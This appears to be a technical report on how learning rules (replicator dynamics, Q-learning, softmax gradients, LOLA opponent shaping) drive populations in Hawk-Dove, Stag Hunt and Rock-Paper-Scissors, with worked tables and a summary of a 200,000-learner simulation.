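The first term in the brackets comes from the replicator equation. The second is zero at x = ½ and otherwise pulls x towards ½. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) credits the general version of this result to Karl Tuyls and colleagues. An ordinary Q-learner follows the equation only roughly, because it updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, and its estimates for rare actions lag behind. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects this by making larger updates for rare actions.

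The pull in the second term comes from forgetting. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) obtained the same two terms for learners who add up past payoffs but gradually forget them. If they forget nothing, the second term vanishes, leaving the replicator equation. Computer scientists call that case exponential weights.

Learning stops changing x at a quantal response equilibrium, where ln(x/(1 − x)) = βD. The table below gives the solutions for Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 8, and for Stag Hunt with s = 1.8.

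| Payoff sensitivity β | Hawk-Dove: final share of Hawk | Stag Hunt: final share of Stag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 45% from any start |
| 3 | 31% | 7% from any start |
| 5 | 29% | 98% from above 60%, otherwise 1% |
| 10 | 27% | Almost 100% from above 57%, otherwise almost 0% |
| No exploration | 25% | 100% from above 56%, otherwise 0% |

Exploration only shifts the proportions of Hawk and Dove in Hawk-Dove, but it can eliminate the stag-hunting outcome in Stag Hunt. Once β falls below about 3.1, a population of stag hunters makes so many exploratory moves that hunting stag is no longer worthwhile, and the population shifts to Hare.

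### Best response and fictitious play

A player who knows the payoff table can work out which action is best against what others are doing. Fictitious play bases that reply on a tally of the opponent's past moves. In the population version, a small fraction of the players reconsider at each moment, and all of them adopt the best reply to the current shares. Where A is the better action,

dx/dt = 1 − x,

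and where B is better, dx/dt = −x.

Under best response, only the sign of D matters, not its size. A Hawk-Dove population with V = 2 and C = 4 that starts at 20 per cent Hawks reaches 50 per cent after 0.47 units of time and stays there, while under the replicator equation it approaches 50 per cent but never reaches it. Best response can also bring back an action that nobody is using, which copying and simple reinforcement cannot do.

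### Gradient learning on softmax policies

Most modern reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's parameters in whichever direction raises the expected payoff fastest. In a small game, the parameters are usually one number per action, called its preference, and softmax turns preferences into probabilities. Let a and b be the preferences for A and B, so that x = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ). Raising a by a tiny amount raises x by x(1 − x) times that amount, and raising b lowers it just as much. Each unit of x is worth D. The gradient step therefore changes the preferences at the rates

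da/dt = x(1 − x)D and db/dt = −x(1 − x)D.

The gap a − b grows at the sum of these, 2x(1 − x)D. But x itself changes at only x(1 − x) times the rate of the gap, which gives

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²D.

The factor x(1 − x) enters twice, once when payoffs change the preferences and again when preferences change the policy. Bouteiller and colleagues note that, for any number of actions, the gradient update for the preferences has the same form as the replicator update for the shares. Their opponent-aware learner adds terms for the opponent's next step. A policy with one parameter instead of two would lose the factor 2 but keep the squares.

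The gradient learner moves at 2x(1 − x) times the replicator's speed, so it is half as fast at x = ½ and far slower near a pure policy. The times in the table assume that A is better by 1 throughout.

| Starting probability of A | Gradient learner is slower by a factor of | Time to reach 50%, replicator | Time to reach 50%, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 4.6 | 54 |
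| 0.1% | 500.5 | 6.9 | 506 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting probability adds 2.3 to the replicator's time but soon multiplies the gradient learner's by about ten.

In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) compared a softmax gradient learner with exponential weights in Matching Pennies, against an opponent that played heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also had a third action that always lost. They measured regret, the shortfall compared with the best single action in hindsight. The softmax gradient learner's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, because by the time of the switch it had almost stopped playing the action it now needed. Under exponential weights, regret stayed constant. Their one-line change to the gradient algorithm skips the gradient step through the softmax, so that each preference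 moves by the action's payoff advantage alone, which restores the replicator equation.

With three or more actions, a gradient learner can move towards a suboptimal action. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, studied a learner choosing among three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which it initially picked 1, 5 and 94 per cent of the time. At first, the preference for the second-best action rose more than four times as fast as the preference for the best, mainly because the learner tried it five times as often. The learner moved towards the second-best action and needed over 7,000 updates to move away from it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation in which such a learner spent about 8 million updates almost always choosing a suboptimal action.

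The worst action keeps the learner trapped. While the learner still plays it occasionally, it lowers the average payoff, so the common action looks better than average and the learner plays it more often. Mei and Osband reduce this effect by giving little weight to rare actions that do badly, which makes the escape much faster.

The same problem can occur in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Suppose wins and losses are both worth 1 and everyone plays Rock 90 per cent of the time, Paper 1 per cent and Scissors 9 per cent. Paper earns 0.81, Rock 0.08 and Scissors −0.89. Under the replicator equation, Paper's share grows at a rate of 0.0081. Under the softmax gradient, the preference for Rock rises about nine times as fast as the preference for Paper, so Paper becomes rarer even though it has by far the highest payoff. Its share recovers only when Scissors has almost disappeared.

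### Which games tell the rules apart

With two actions in one population, the replicator equation, best response and the softmax gradient all move the population in the same direction and differ only in speed, because each multiplies D by something positive or follows its sign. If a simulated Hawk-Dove or Stag Hunt population of identical learners ends up somewhere other than where these rules lead, the cause must be noise, exploration, step size or a learning rule that does not follow payoffs at all. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, however, rules that all respond sensibly to payoffs take the population along different paths.

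| Rule, in one population of identical learners | Hawk-Dove | Stag Hunt | Rock-Paper-Scissors, wins equal to losses | Rock-Paper-Scissors, losses larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or simple reinforcement, small steps | Settles at V/C | Splits at 1/s | Closed loops | Spirals out to the corners |
| Q-learning with softmax exploration | Settles between V/C and ½ | Threshold shifts, and one outcome can vanish | Spirals in to equal thirds | Equal thirds if sensitivity is low, otherwise a lasting cycle |
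| Best response | Settles at V/C | Splits at 1/s | Spirals in to equal thirds | Shapley triangle |
| Softmax gradient, small steps | Settles at V/C, slowly from near-pure starts | Splits at 1/s, slowly from near-pure starts | Closed loops with long stops near the corners | Spirals out, more gradually |
| Exponential weights, large steps | Alternates or becomes chaotic | Splits at 1/s | Spirals out | Spirals out |

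For Q-learners, the boundary in the last column is a sensitivity β of 6/(l − w). If a win pays 1 and a loss costs 2, play settles at equal thirds when β is below 6 and keeps cycling when it is above. The gradient learner's outward spiral is gentler than the replicator's. With the same payoffs, if the rarest action has a share of 1 per cent in one phase, the rarest action in the next has a share of about 0.35 per cent under the gradient learner and 0.01 per cent under the replicator equation.

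Large steps cause trouble in Hawk-Dove because the population can jump over the stable mix. Take V = 2 and C = 4, and let everyone update at once by exponential weights. With a step size below 4, the population still settles at half Hawks. At 6, it ends up alternating between 7 and 93 per cent. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three processes that all become the replicator equation when the steps are tiny, in a class of games that includes Hawk-Dove:

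- Reproduction in separate generations settles at the stable mix whatever the step size.
- Copying always settles if the stable share of either action is below a third. If it is between about 44 and 56 per cent, large enough steps make the population chaotic, which means that tiny differences in the starting point lead to quite different paths.
- Exponential weights become chaotic at large enough steps unless the stable mix is exactly half and half, in which case the population alternates.

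Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, had already found periodic and chaotic motion in a stepwise replicator equation with only two types, but the steps have to be very large. At a step size of 4, a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of playing Hawk by 55 in one round. Such motion is a serious concern when everyone in a population reacts strongly to the same information at the same moment, and much less so when only a few individuals revise at a time.

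Stag Hunt does not have this problem. Each step moves the population further from the threshold, so a step of any size cannot carry it across. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, by contrast, exponential weights spiral outwards at any fixed step size, because each step follows a straight line and ends outside the curved loop.

### Chaos between two Rock-Paper-Scissors learners

Under the smooth replicator equation, the state of a single Rock-Paper-Scissors population moves within a two-dimensional triangle, so it cannot be chaotic. Describing two separate learners takes four numbers. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two fixed players who each follow the replicator equation against the other. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. A tie gives one player a small amount ε and takes the same amount from the other, so the game remains zero-sum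 and its only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

When ε is 0, the players circle the equilibrium in regular patterns that never quite repeat. When ε is 0.25, three of the five starting points that Sato and colleagues list lead to chaos, and when it is 0.5, four of them do. In the fastest case at 0.25, a small difference between two starting points grows by about 5 per cent per unit of time, doubling roughly every 14 units. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that nobody could tell in advance which kind a given starting point will lead to.

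On average, the players earn exactly what they would at equilibrium. Their payoffs vary more over time, so only a risk-averse player has a reason to prefer the equilibrium.

Sato and colleagues argue that clever players who fail to reach equilibrium should be expected to play chaotically. If a learner's behaviour cycles regularly, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit it, so a sensible learner would change its rule. Chaotic play cannot be exploited this way. They also conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learning always ends in equilibrium or chaos, but this is unproven, and their two players do not try to predict each other.

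When the game is close to zero-sum, the chaos also depends on perfect memory. Sato and Crutchfield found that players who forget slightly can settle at the equilibrium in such games. *Mutation in Evolutionary Game Dynamics and Learning* (Bauer, 2020) proves that a little mutation, the evolutionary counterpart of exploration, stabilises equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. Chaos can survive forgetting if the game is further from zero-sum. In one of Sato and Crutchfield's examples, play is chaotic when a tie is worth 0.5 to one player and −0.365 to the other, but follows a regular cycle when the second value is raised to 0.025.

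### A map of two-action games

Real players probably follow none of these rules exactly. In *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2022) use a family of rules that includes most of them as special cases. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced this family, called experience-weighted attraction, in 1999, and it describes behaviour in experiments fairly well. Each player keeps a score for each action and chooses by softmax. Besides payoff sensitivity β, the rule has three settings between 0 and 1: memory loss α, the weight δ given to payoffs the player would have earned from actions not taken, and κ, which is 1 if payoffs add up over time and 0 if they are averaged.

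| Special case | Memory loss α | Sensitivity β | Forgone payoffs δ | Adding up κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last move | 1 | Infinite | 1 | Any |
| Fictitious play | 0 | Infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Replicator equation for two populations | 0 | Close to 0 | 1 | Above 0 |
| Reinforcement only | Any | Any | 0 | Any |

Values estimated from experiments usually fall between these cases. Pangallo and colleagues mapped what happens in this range when the same two players meet repeatedly. They removed chance by letting the players observe very many rounds between updates. When they restored chance in simulations, the results were mostly similar but less sharply defined.

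When payoffs add up and players take forgone payoffs fully into account, the ratio β/α determines the outcome in Hawk-Dove and Stag Hunt. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, both players keep mixing evenly if the ratio is below 2, while above 2 one becomes mostly a Hawk and the other mostly a Dove.

In coordination games such as Stag Hunt, a low enough ratio leaves only one resting point. Pangallo and colleagues say this helps players reach the equilibrium that is better for both. That is true of their examples, but in their equations the surviving outcome is the risk-dominant one. In Stag Hunt with s = 1.8, that outcome is Hare, so forgetful players lose the better outcome, as the Q-learners did.

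In cyclic games such as Matching Pennies, memory can either help players settle down or prevent them from doing so. The table gives the highest sensitivity at which two players settle down when a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1.

| Memory loss | Payoffs add up | Payoffs average out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% per round | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 1% per round | 0.14 | 14 |

If players average their past payoffs, a long memory gives each new payoff less weight, so they react less strongly to it. If they add the payoffs up instead, a long memory lets the actions' scores grow far apart, so players commit heavily to one action and then have to switch back. Beyond these limits, play cycles or becomes chaotic, and chaos is even more widespread in games with many actions.

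Ignoring forgone payoffs can change the outcome of learning even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Pangallo and colleagues studied, with perfect memory, mutual cooperation becomes stable once δ, the weight on forgone payoffs, falls below two-thirds. A player who cooperates 90 per cent of the time adds to the score for cooperation nine times as often as to the score for defection, so cooperation's score can keep rising faster even though each defection pays more. Cross's rule avoids this by giving a rare action a larger boost each time the player takes it. Reinforcement without that correction can make the worse-paying action more common, so it is an exception to the claim that all learning rules move a two-action population the same way.

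## Populations whose members learn from different starting points

A population of learners who follow Cross's reinforcement rule obeys the replicator equation only if they all have the same policy. Otherwise, two populations with the same overall action frequencies can change at different speeds, or even end up with different frequencies.

In a Stag Hunt with s = 1.8 where 60 per cent of all moves are Stag, Stag earns 1.08 on average and Hare earns 1, an advantage of 0.08 for Stag. A Cross learner who plays Stag with probability x changes that probability at the rate 0.08 × x(1 − x). The rate is highest for a learner who plays both actions equally often and zero for one who always plays the same action. How fast the overall share of Stag grows therefore depends on how x is distributed across the population. The last column of the table shows how fast that share grows if members never learn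 but pass on fixed policies to their offspring, as in Karev's version of the replicator equation.

| Population | Growth of Stag through learning | Growth of Stag through inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays Stag 60% of the time | 0.0192 | 0 |
| Half play Stag 95% of the time, half 25% | 0.0094 | 0.0098 |
| 60% always play Stag, 40% always play Hare | 0 | 0.0192 |

Each row adds up to 0.0192, the rate in the replicator equation, so variety speeds up evolution by inheritance by the same amount that it slows down this kind of learning.

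The uniform population of learners reaches 90 per cent Stag after about 5.9 units of time, and the divided one after about 9.3. Both move toward Stag because it gives every learner a higher expected payoff. With two actions and fixed payoffs, differences in Cross learners' starting points affect only the speed of this change, unless some learners play only one action.

### An equation for the whole distribution

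To follow such a population, one has to keep track of how many learners have each policy. Let p(x, t) be the density of learners who play action A with probability x at time t, and let D again be A's payoff advantage. The equation is

∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x [p × x(1 − x)D].

The expression in brackets is the flow of learners past the policy x, which is their density times their speed. The density at a policy rises when more learners arrive there than leave. Physicists use equations of the same form, called continuity equations, for moving fluids. Lahkar and Seymour derived this equation for Cross learners with any number of actions and called it the replicator continuity equation. If everyone starts with the same policy, they all move together, and the equation reduces to the ordinary replicator equation.

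*The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (Hu, Leung and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to other learning rules, provided everyone uses the same rule with the same settings. Its predictions closely matched simulations of 1,000 learners.

Differences between learners can last indefinitely. Lahkar and Seymour give a two-action example in which the average policy converges to a mixed equilibrium while individuals continue to differ, and Hawk-Dove shows how this can happen. Under Cross's rule with small steps, everyone's odds of playing Hawk, x/(1 − x), change by the same factor. Let V = 2 and C = 4, and suppose half the learners start by playing Hawk 10 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Hawk pays better than Dove until it makes up half of all moves, which happens when everyone's odds have tripled,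 to 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. The first group then plays Hawk 25 per cent of the time and the second 75 per cent. The gap between them has grown from 40 to 50 percentage points, and nobody has a reason to change because Hawk and Dove now pay the same.

When learners adjust in larger steps, chance drives them further apart. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, found that learners using a related reinforcement rule eventually become permanent Hawks or permanent Doves, in proportions close to the mixed equilibrium.

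With three actions, initial variety can also change which outcome a population reaches, as Lahkar and Seymour showed for coordination games. Suppose two players earn 1 each if they choose the same action out of A, B and C, and nothing otherwise. Consider a population with two groups:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of members | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 60% of members | 1% | 54% | 45% |
| **Average** | 39.8% | 32.8% | 27.4% |

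If everyone used the average policy, A would have the highest payoff throughout and would take over. In the divided population, A also starts with the highest payoff, but the larger group rarely plays it and so learns little about it. That group soon settles on B, which then makes up nearly 60 per cent of all moves, and the smaller group eventually switches to B as well. This cannot happen with only two actions, because the larger group switches to B from a third action.

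### Differences in belief

When learners respond to beliefs instead of rewards, two actions are enough for differences in starting points to change the outcome. Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, studied a Stag Hunt between two populations. Two stag hunters earn 4 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. If a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 2. Each player has a belief about how often the other population hunts stag, chooses an action by softmax, and updates the belief after seeing what that population did on average. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff if the player believes the other population hunts stag more than a third of the time. In simulations where the average belief started at 30 per cent in both populations, the players ended up hunting hare if their initial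 beliefs were similar and stag if those beliefs varied widely.

The reason is that softmax responses are not proportional to beliefs. With a payoff sensitivity of 10, a player who believes that 30 per cent of players hunt stag will hunt stag 27 per cent of the time. If everyone holds that belief, they all see less stag hunting than they expected, so they lower their beliefs and hunt stag less. Suppose instead that half believe 10 per cent and half believe 50 per cent. The pessimists almost never hunt stag and the optimists almost always do, so about half of all moves are Stag. The pessimists raise their beliefs in response, and start hunting stag too once those beliefs pass one third.

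Hu and colleagues conclude that variety in starting beliefs helps players reach the better equilibrium, but this depends on the payoffs. In the Stag Hunt with s = 1.8, Stag is the better choice only when more than 56 per cent of players hunt stag. If everyone starts out believing that 60 per cent do, they all end up hunting stag. If half believe 40 per cent and half believe 80, with the same payoff sensitivity, only 52 per cent of moves are Stag at first, the optimists lose confidence, and everyone ends up hunting hare.

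In both examples, varied starting beliefs help the risk-dominant action. When beliefs lie well to either side of the threshold, about half the players choose each action, which favours Stag if the threshold is below one half and Hare if it is above. Stag is risk-dominant in the game Hu and colleagues use, although they describe Hare that way, because Stag earns 2 on average against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, while Hare earns 1.5.

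The differences in initial beliefs that decide the outcome disappear over time. Beliefs converge because everyone sees the same average behaviour, and Hu and colleagues prove that this happens in any game. If players give their initial beliefs as much weight as nine rounds of experience, the variance in beliefs falls to 1 per cent of its starting value after 90 rounds. By then both populations are nearly uniform, and their beliefs no longer show why one hunted stag and the other hare.

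### Q-learners with the same policy

Even the full distribution of policies is not enough to predict how a population of Q-learners will change, because two learners with the same policy can respond differently to the same payoff. Suppose two learners with a payoff sensitivity of 3 both play A half the time. One estimates that each action is worth 0, and the other that each is worth 1. Both now play A and earn 0.5. If each learner's estimate for A moves a tenth of the way towards that payoff, the first learner's rises to 0.05 and the second's falls to 0.95. The first will next play A with probability 54 per cent and the second with probability 46 per cent.

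Hu, Leung and colleagues therefore track the distribution of the learners' estimates in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games* (AAMAS 2022). Their continuity equation also accounts for the fact that Q-learners are slow to correct their estimates for actions they rarely take. The older replicator equation with an exploration term leaves this out and treats learners with the same policy as identical.

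They compared both equations with simulations of 1,000 learners choosing between Mac and Windows computers. Like Stag Hunt, this game has two stable outcomes. In one version, Mac is the better choice if more than 20 per cent of learners use it, but after ten rounds this threshold rises to 50 per cent. Slightly more than 20 per cent of the learners start with Mac. The older equation predicts that the population will quickly move to Mac, but in all 100 simulations the population ended up using Windows.

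This difference arises because the population learns faster under the older equation than the actual learners did. The share of Mac users can keep growing after the payoffs change if it has already passed 50 per cent, and under the older equation it passes that level in time. The actual learners were slower because each corrected only one estimate per round.

The older equation can also predict the wrong direction of change. In a version with fixed payoffs, about 25 per cent of the learners initially chose Mac, more than the 20 per cent needed to make it the better choice, but Mac's share still fell for about 50 rounds before rising. Hu and colleagues traced the fall to high payoff sensitivity. Learners who start with low estimates for both products, but a slightly higher one for Windows, mostly choose Windows and find it better than expected. They raise their estimate of Windows at once,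 but they seldom try Mac and so seldom correct their estimate of it. When the researchers lowered the payoff sensitivity, the learners tried both products more often and the initial fall disappeared.

The new equation is less reliable for populations of only a few dozen, and for those whose initial estimates fall into sharply separate groups.

### Two learning styles in one population

Members can also differ in how they learn. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, compared two ways of imitating a randomly chosen person. Under the first, the more an action earns, the more likely a player is to copy it, which produces the replicator equation. Under the second, called imitate the best, a player copies that person's action only if no other action currently earns more. Golman constructed a coordination game with five actions in which the first way leads to action 3 from almost any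 starting point, the second to action 2, and any mixture of the two to action 4.

Action 5 is disastrous. Action 1 yields a large payoff against action 5 but nothing against any other action. Action 2 yields a high payoff unless others play 3 or 4, when it does very badly. Actions 3 and 4 are safer. Action 3 yields a slightly higher payoff once everyone plays it, and action 4 yields almost the same payoff whatever others do.

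- Under imitate the best, players abandon actions 2 to 5 equally fast in favour of action 1. When 5 has become rare, action 1 no longer pays. By then 3 and 4 are rare too, so action 2 is safe and takes over.
- Under the replicator equation, action 5 is so bad that all the others do better than average and spread. Actions 3 and 4 remain common enough to keep out action 2, and action 3 then wins because it benefits more from its own spread.
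- When players use both styles, 3 and 4 decline, but slowly enough to keep out action 2. Action 4 does better than 3 while action 1 is common, and it becomes the best reply before 3 can catch up.

Even a small chance of using the second style is enough to change the outcome if the payoffs are sufficiently extreme. Golman proved this for players who each switch between the two styles at random. A population in which some members always use one style and the rest always use the other is harder to analyse, but behaves the same way in at least some games. The result is a strong reason not to predict a mixed population by averaging the outcomes of its parts, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary games, since this one has a very unusual payoff table. In a two-action game within one population, both styles favour the action that currently earns more, so combining them cannot produce a new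 outcome.

Under most learning rules, a population playing a coordination game must end with everyone at the same equilibrium. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows that differences in information can prevent this even when there are only two actions. A mixture of both actions can be stable if some players, but not all, judge by a small sample of what others do. Players then continue to miscoordinate, much as some poorly informed buyers and sellers continue to fight in Hawk-Dove.

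### Fast and slow learners

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, let members of a large population differ in both starting policy and learning rate. They studied a congestion game rather than one of the three games in this report. Each member chooses between two routes, and a route's cost is proportional to the number of people using it. The two costs are equal when a share b of the population takes route 1.

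Everyone learns by exponential weights. If the share on route 1 is X, a learner with learning rate a multiplies its odds of taking that route by

exp(−a(X − b)).

Exponential weights give the same update in Hawk-Dove, with Hawk in place of route 1, V/C in place of b, and a equal to the step size times C/2. The results about how people's choices change therefore also hold in Hawk-Dove, although the payoffs from those choices differ.

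If every learning rate is below 8, the population settles where the routes have equal costs, but the individual policies depend on where the learners started. In one example, b is 0.3. Half the population starts with a 20 per cent chance of taking route 1, and the other half, which learns three times as fast, starts with a 60 per cent chance. If both halves learn slowly, they settle at about 17 and 43 per cent, which averages 30 per cent.

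Near the balance, a small excess on route 1 shrinks from one round to the next as long as the average of a × x(1 − x) across the population is below 2. Since x(1 − x) is never more than a quarter, this always holds for rates below 8, which is where the limit comes from. Learners who nearly always take the same route contribute little to this average, so variety, which slowed the Cross learners, prevents overshooting here and lets the population tolerate larger steps. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, a uniform population stops settling at a step size of 4, but one divided between 25 and 75 per cent Hawk remains stable up to about 5.3.

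Different starting points only postpone chaos. Bielawski and colleagues prove that if one of the two routes is slower than the other for the same amount of traffic, the population still becomes chaotic once everyone's learning rate is high enough. This requires very large learning steps, as it does in a uniform population. Such steps are implausible for most commuters but easy to set in an automated system.

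Even in the chaotic case, the share on route 1 averages b over time, and each route's average cost is the same as at equilibrium. People's average cost is still higher than at equilibrium, because more people are on a route when its cost is high. Suppose b is 0.3 and the cost is 0.7 times the share on route 1, or 0.3 times the share on route 2. At equilibrium everyone's cost is 0.21. If the share on route 1 is instead 10 per cent on half the days and 50 per cent on the others, it still averages 30 per cent, but the average cost per person rises to 0.25. The individual learners' averages differ from one another and may never settle.

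Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, add a belief about the risk of a rare disaster on one route. All members share this belief, so the population is uniform, but it now has a memory as well as a policy. The equilibrium can then be stable even though other starting points can lead to cycles or chaos. Two populations with the same traffic today could therefore behave differently if they hold different beliefs about the risk. Metaxas and Sapsis leave populations whose members disagree about the risk to future work.

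## An experiment with 200,000 learners in all three games

In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 individual learners in each of the three games. Some were naive learners, which treat the opponent's policy as fixed. Others used LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which takes into account the opponent's next learning step. An early version of the paper, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame's *Evolution with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2024), describes several of the runs in more detail.

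Every learner has a softmax policy with one preference per action. The starting preferences follow a bell curve centred on equal probabilities, so the population's average policy starts close to an even mix. At every step the computer pairs the learners at random, and both members of each pair update their policies once. Learners have no memory of earlier rounds and keep the same learning rule throughout.

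Each learner uses its opponent's exact policy to calculate how its own expected payoff would change, so the pairs don't play out actual moves. Once a run has started, only the pairing is random. Bouteiller and colleagues derived matrix formulas for both kinds of update, so a laptop with a good graphics card can take the whole population through thousands of steps in seconds.

They expected the population to behave much like a single learner in self-play, because a random opponent's move is in effect a draw from the population's average policy. They were right about Stag Hunt but wrong about Hawk-Dove.

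### The LOLA update, term by term

Take a game with actions A and B, in which the learner plays A with probability x and the opponent plays it with probability y. The update depends on four quantities:

- D is the learner's gain from playing A instead of B, given y.
- D′ is the opponent's gain from playing A instead of B, given x.
- G is the learner's gain if the opponent plays A instead of B, given x.
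- k is the amount by which A's advantage for one player rises when the other switches from B to A.

A naive learner's push towards A is simply D. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed that a learner should instead maximise its payoff as it will be after the opponent has taken one naive step. For a softmax gradient learner, that step changes y by about

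Δy = 2ηy²(1 − y)²D′,

where η is the learning rate that the LOLA learner assumes the opponent has, also called the look-ahead rate. The learner's payoff after the step is roughly its present payoff plus G × Δy.

When x rises, the present payoff rises at the rate D. The product G × Δy changes for two reasons, because G rises at the rate k and Δy rises at the rate 2ηy²(1 − y)²k. The full push towards A is therefore

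D + kΔy + G × 2ηy²(1 − y)²k.

The second term adjusts for the opponent's expected step. The third, the shaping term, measures how the learner's behaviour changes that step and what the change is worth to the learner. Foerster and colleagues left out the second term to concentrate on shaping, but Bouteiller and colleagues include it. The learner's preferences move by x(1 − x) times the whole push, and this factor affects how fast they move but not in which direction.

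With η = 1, the terms have the following values at two important points. The Stag Hunt column uses s = 1.8 with A as Stag, and the Hawk-Dove column uses V = 2 and C = 6 with A as Hawk.

| Part of the push | Stag Hunt, both players at one half | Hawk-Dove, both players at the equilibrium of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Naive term | −0.1 | 0 |
| Adjustment for the opponent's step | −0.0225 | 0 |
| Shaping term | +0.2025 | +0.59 |
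| **Total** | **+0.08** | **+0.59** |

In both games, the shaping term determines which way the learners move. It moves them to the better outcome in Stag Hunt and away from the equilibrium in Hawk-Dove.

### Stag Hunt: the two rules lead to different outcomes

In the simulations with s = 1.8, a population of naive learners soon ended up hunting hare, and a population of LOLA learners ended up hunting stag.

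Self-play shows why. When both players hunt stag with probability x, the push towards Stag is

(sx − 1) + 2ηx²(1 − x)²s(2sx − 1).

The first part alone is zero at 1/s, or about 0.56, which is the threshold for naive learners. With η = 1, the whole expression is zero at about 0.47, the threshold for LOLA learners. The population starts near one half, between the two thresholds, so naive learners move towards Hare and LOLA learners move towards Stag.

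A LOLA learner at one half would earn slightly more now by hunting hare. But if it hunts stag more often, stag becomes a better choice for its partner. The learner predicts that the partner will then hunt stag more often too, and this expected benefit outweighs the immediate loss.

The contrast depends on s. Starting from exactly one half, naive learners reach Stag if s is above 2, and LOLA learners with η = 1 reach it if s is above about 1.70. The study's value of 1.8 lies between these thresholds, so only the LOLA learners reach Stag. Outside that range, both rules lead to the same outcome.

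The outcome also depends on the look-ahead rate, which is the learning rate that LOLA learners assume for their partners. With s = 1.8, LOLA learners at one half move towards Stag only if this rate is above about 0.56. Below that, they also end up hunting hare. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of dependence in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where LOLA and all the related methods tested learned to defect at a look-ahead rate of 0.03.

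Bouteiller and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of learner. With 85 per cent LOLA learners the population still went to Hare, but with 86 per cent the LOLA learners led the naive ones to Stag. The self-play formula suggests that a much smaller majority would be enough. If everyone started at one half, each LOLA learner would have a push of +0.08 and each naive learner a push of −0.1, so the average would begin to rise with only 56 per cent LOLA learners.

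The likely reason is that the starting policies varied. The factor y²(1 − y)² is largest when the opponent mixes evenly, so LOLA learners predict a smaller policy change from an opponent that already favours one action. Suppose half the learners start by hunting stag 25 per cent of the time and the other half 75 per cent. The two extra terms contribute about 0.10 on average instead of 0.18, barely enough to cancel the naive term even if every learner uses LOLA. The 86 per cent figure therefore probably applies only to this spread of starting policies.

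The required share of LOLA learners also falls as s rises. At s = 2, naive learners start at their own threshold, and in early runs with that payoff, 1 per cent of LOLA learners was enough to move the whole population to Stag. Above 2, naive learners should reach Stag without any LOLA learners.

### Hawk-Dove: too aggressive in pairs, but not in the population

In the later Hawk-Dove runs, two Hawks that fight get −2 each. In the notation used here, V is 2 and C is 6, so the stable share of Hawk play is one third. A naive learner in self-play reaches that share from any mixed start. A LOLA learner in self-play ends up playing Hawk about 70 per cent of the time, so each copy gets about −0.47 instead of the 0.67 it would get at the stable share.

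With these payoffs, the push towards Hawk in self-play is

1 − 3x + 36ηx³(1 − x)².

The last part combines the two LOLA terms and is never negative. A LOLA learner calculates that it will gain by playing Hawk more often, because a learning opponent will then back down. Its opponent makes the same calculation, so both become more aggressive and neither backs down. With η = 1, the expression reaches zero at 0.70. For the payoffs in the early version of the study, where C was 4, the corresponding formula gives 0.73, which also matches the simulation.

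Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, had already called this behaviour "arrogant". Their example was a different game, in which two riders face opposite directions on a tandem bicycle. Here x and y are how hard the two riders pedal. Each rider has a cost of (x + y)², because they are working against each other, but gains 2 for every unit of their own effort. Naive learners stop changing their effort when x + y = 1, but at that point each LOLA learner still expects that pedalling harder will make the other ease off. With a learning rate of 0.1, two identical LOLA riders increase their effort from 0.5 to 0.67 each, and each rider's net cost rises from 0 to 0.44.

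In Hawk-Dove, both naive and LOLA populations split into near-pure Hawks and near-pure Doves, and the average share of Hawk play ended up close to the equilibrium. The LOLA population was therefore not too aggressive overall, contrary to what one might expect from the above. The split took a long time, and in the early runs it was still unclear after 10,000 steps whether every learner would eventually become pure.

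Random pairing causes the split. When the average is one third, a learner that meets a pure Dove gets a push of +1 towards Hawk, and one that meets a pure Hawk gets a push of −2. These pushes cancel out across the population, but individual learners meet different opponents, so their policies drift apart. Softmax learners change very slowly near a pure policy, so those that drift there tend to stay.

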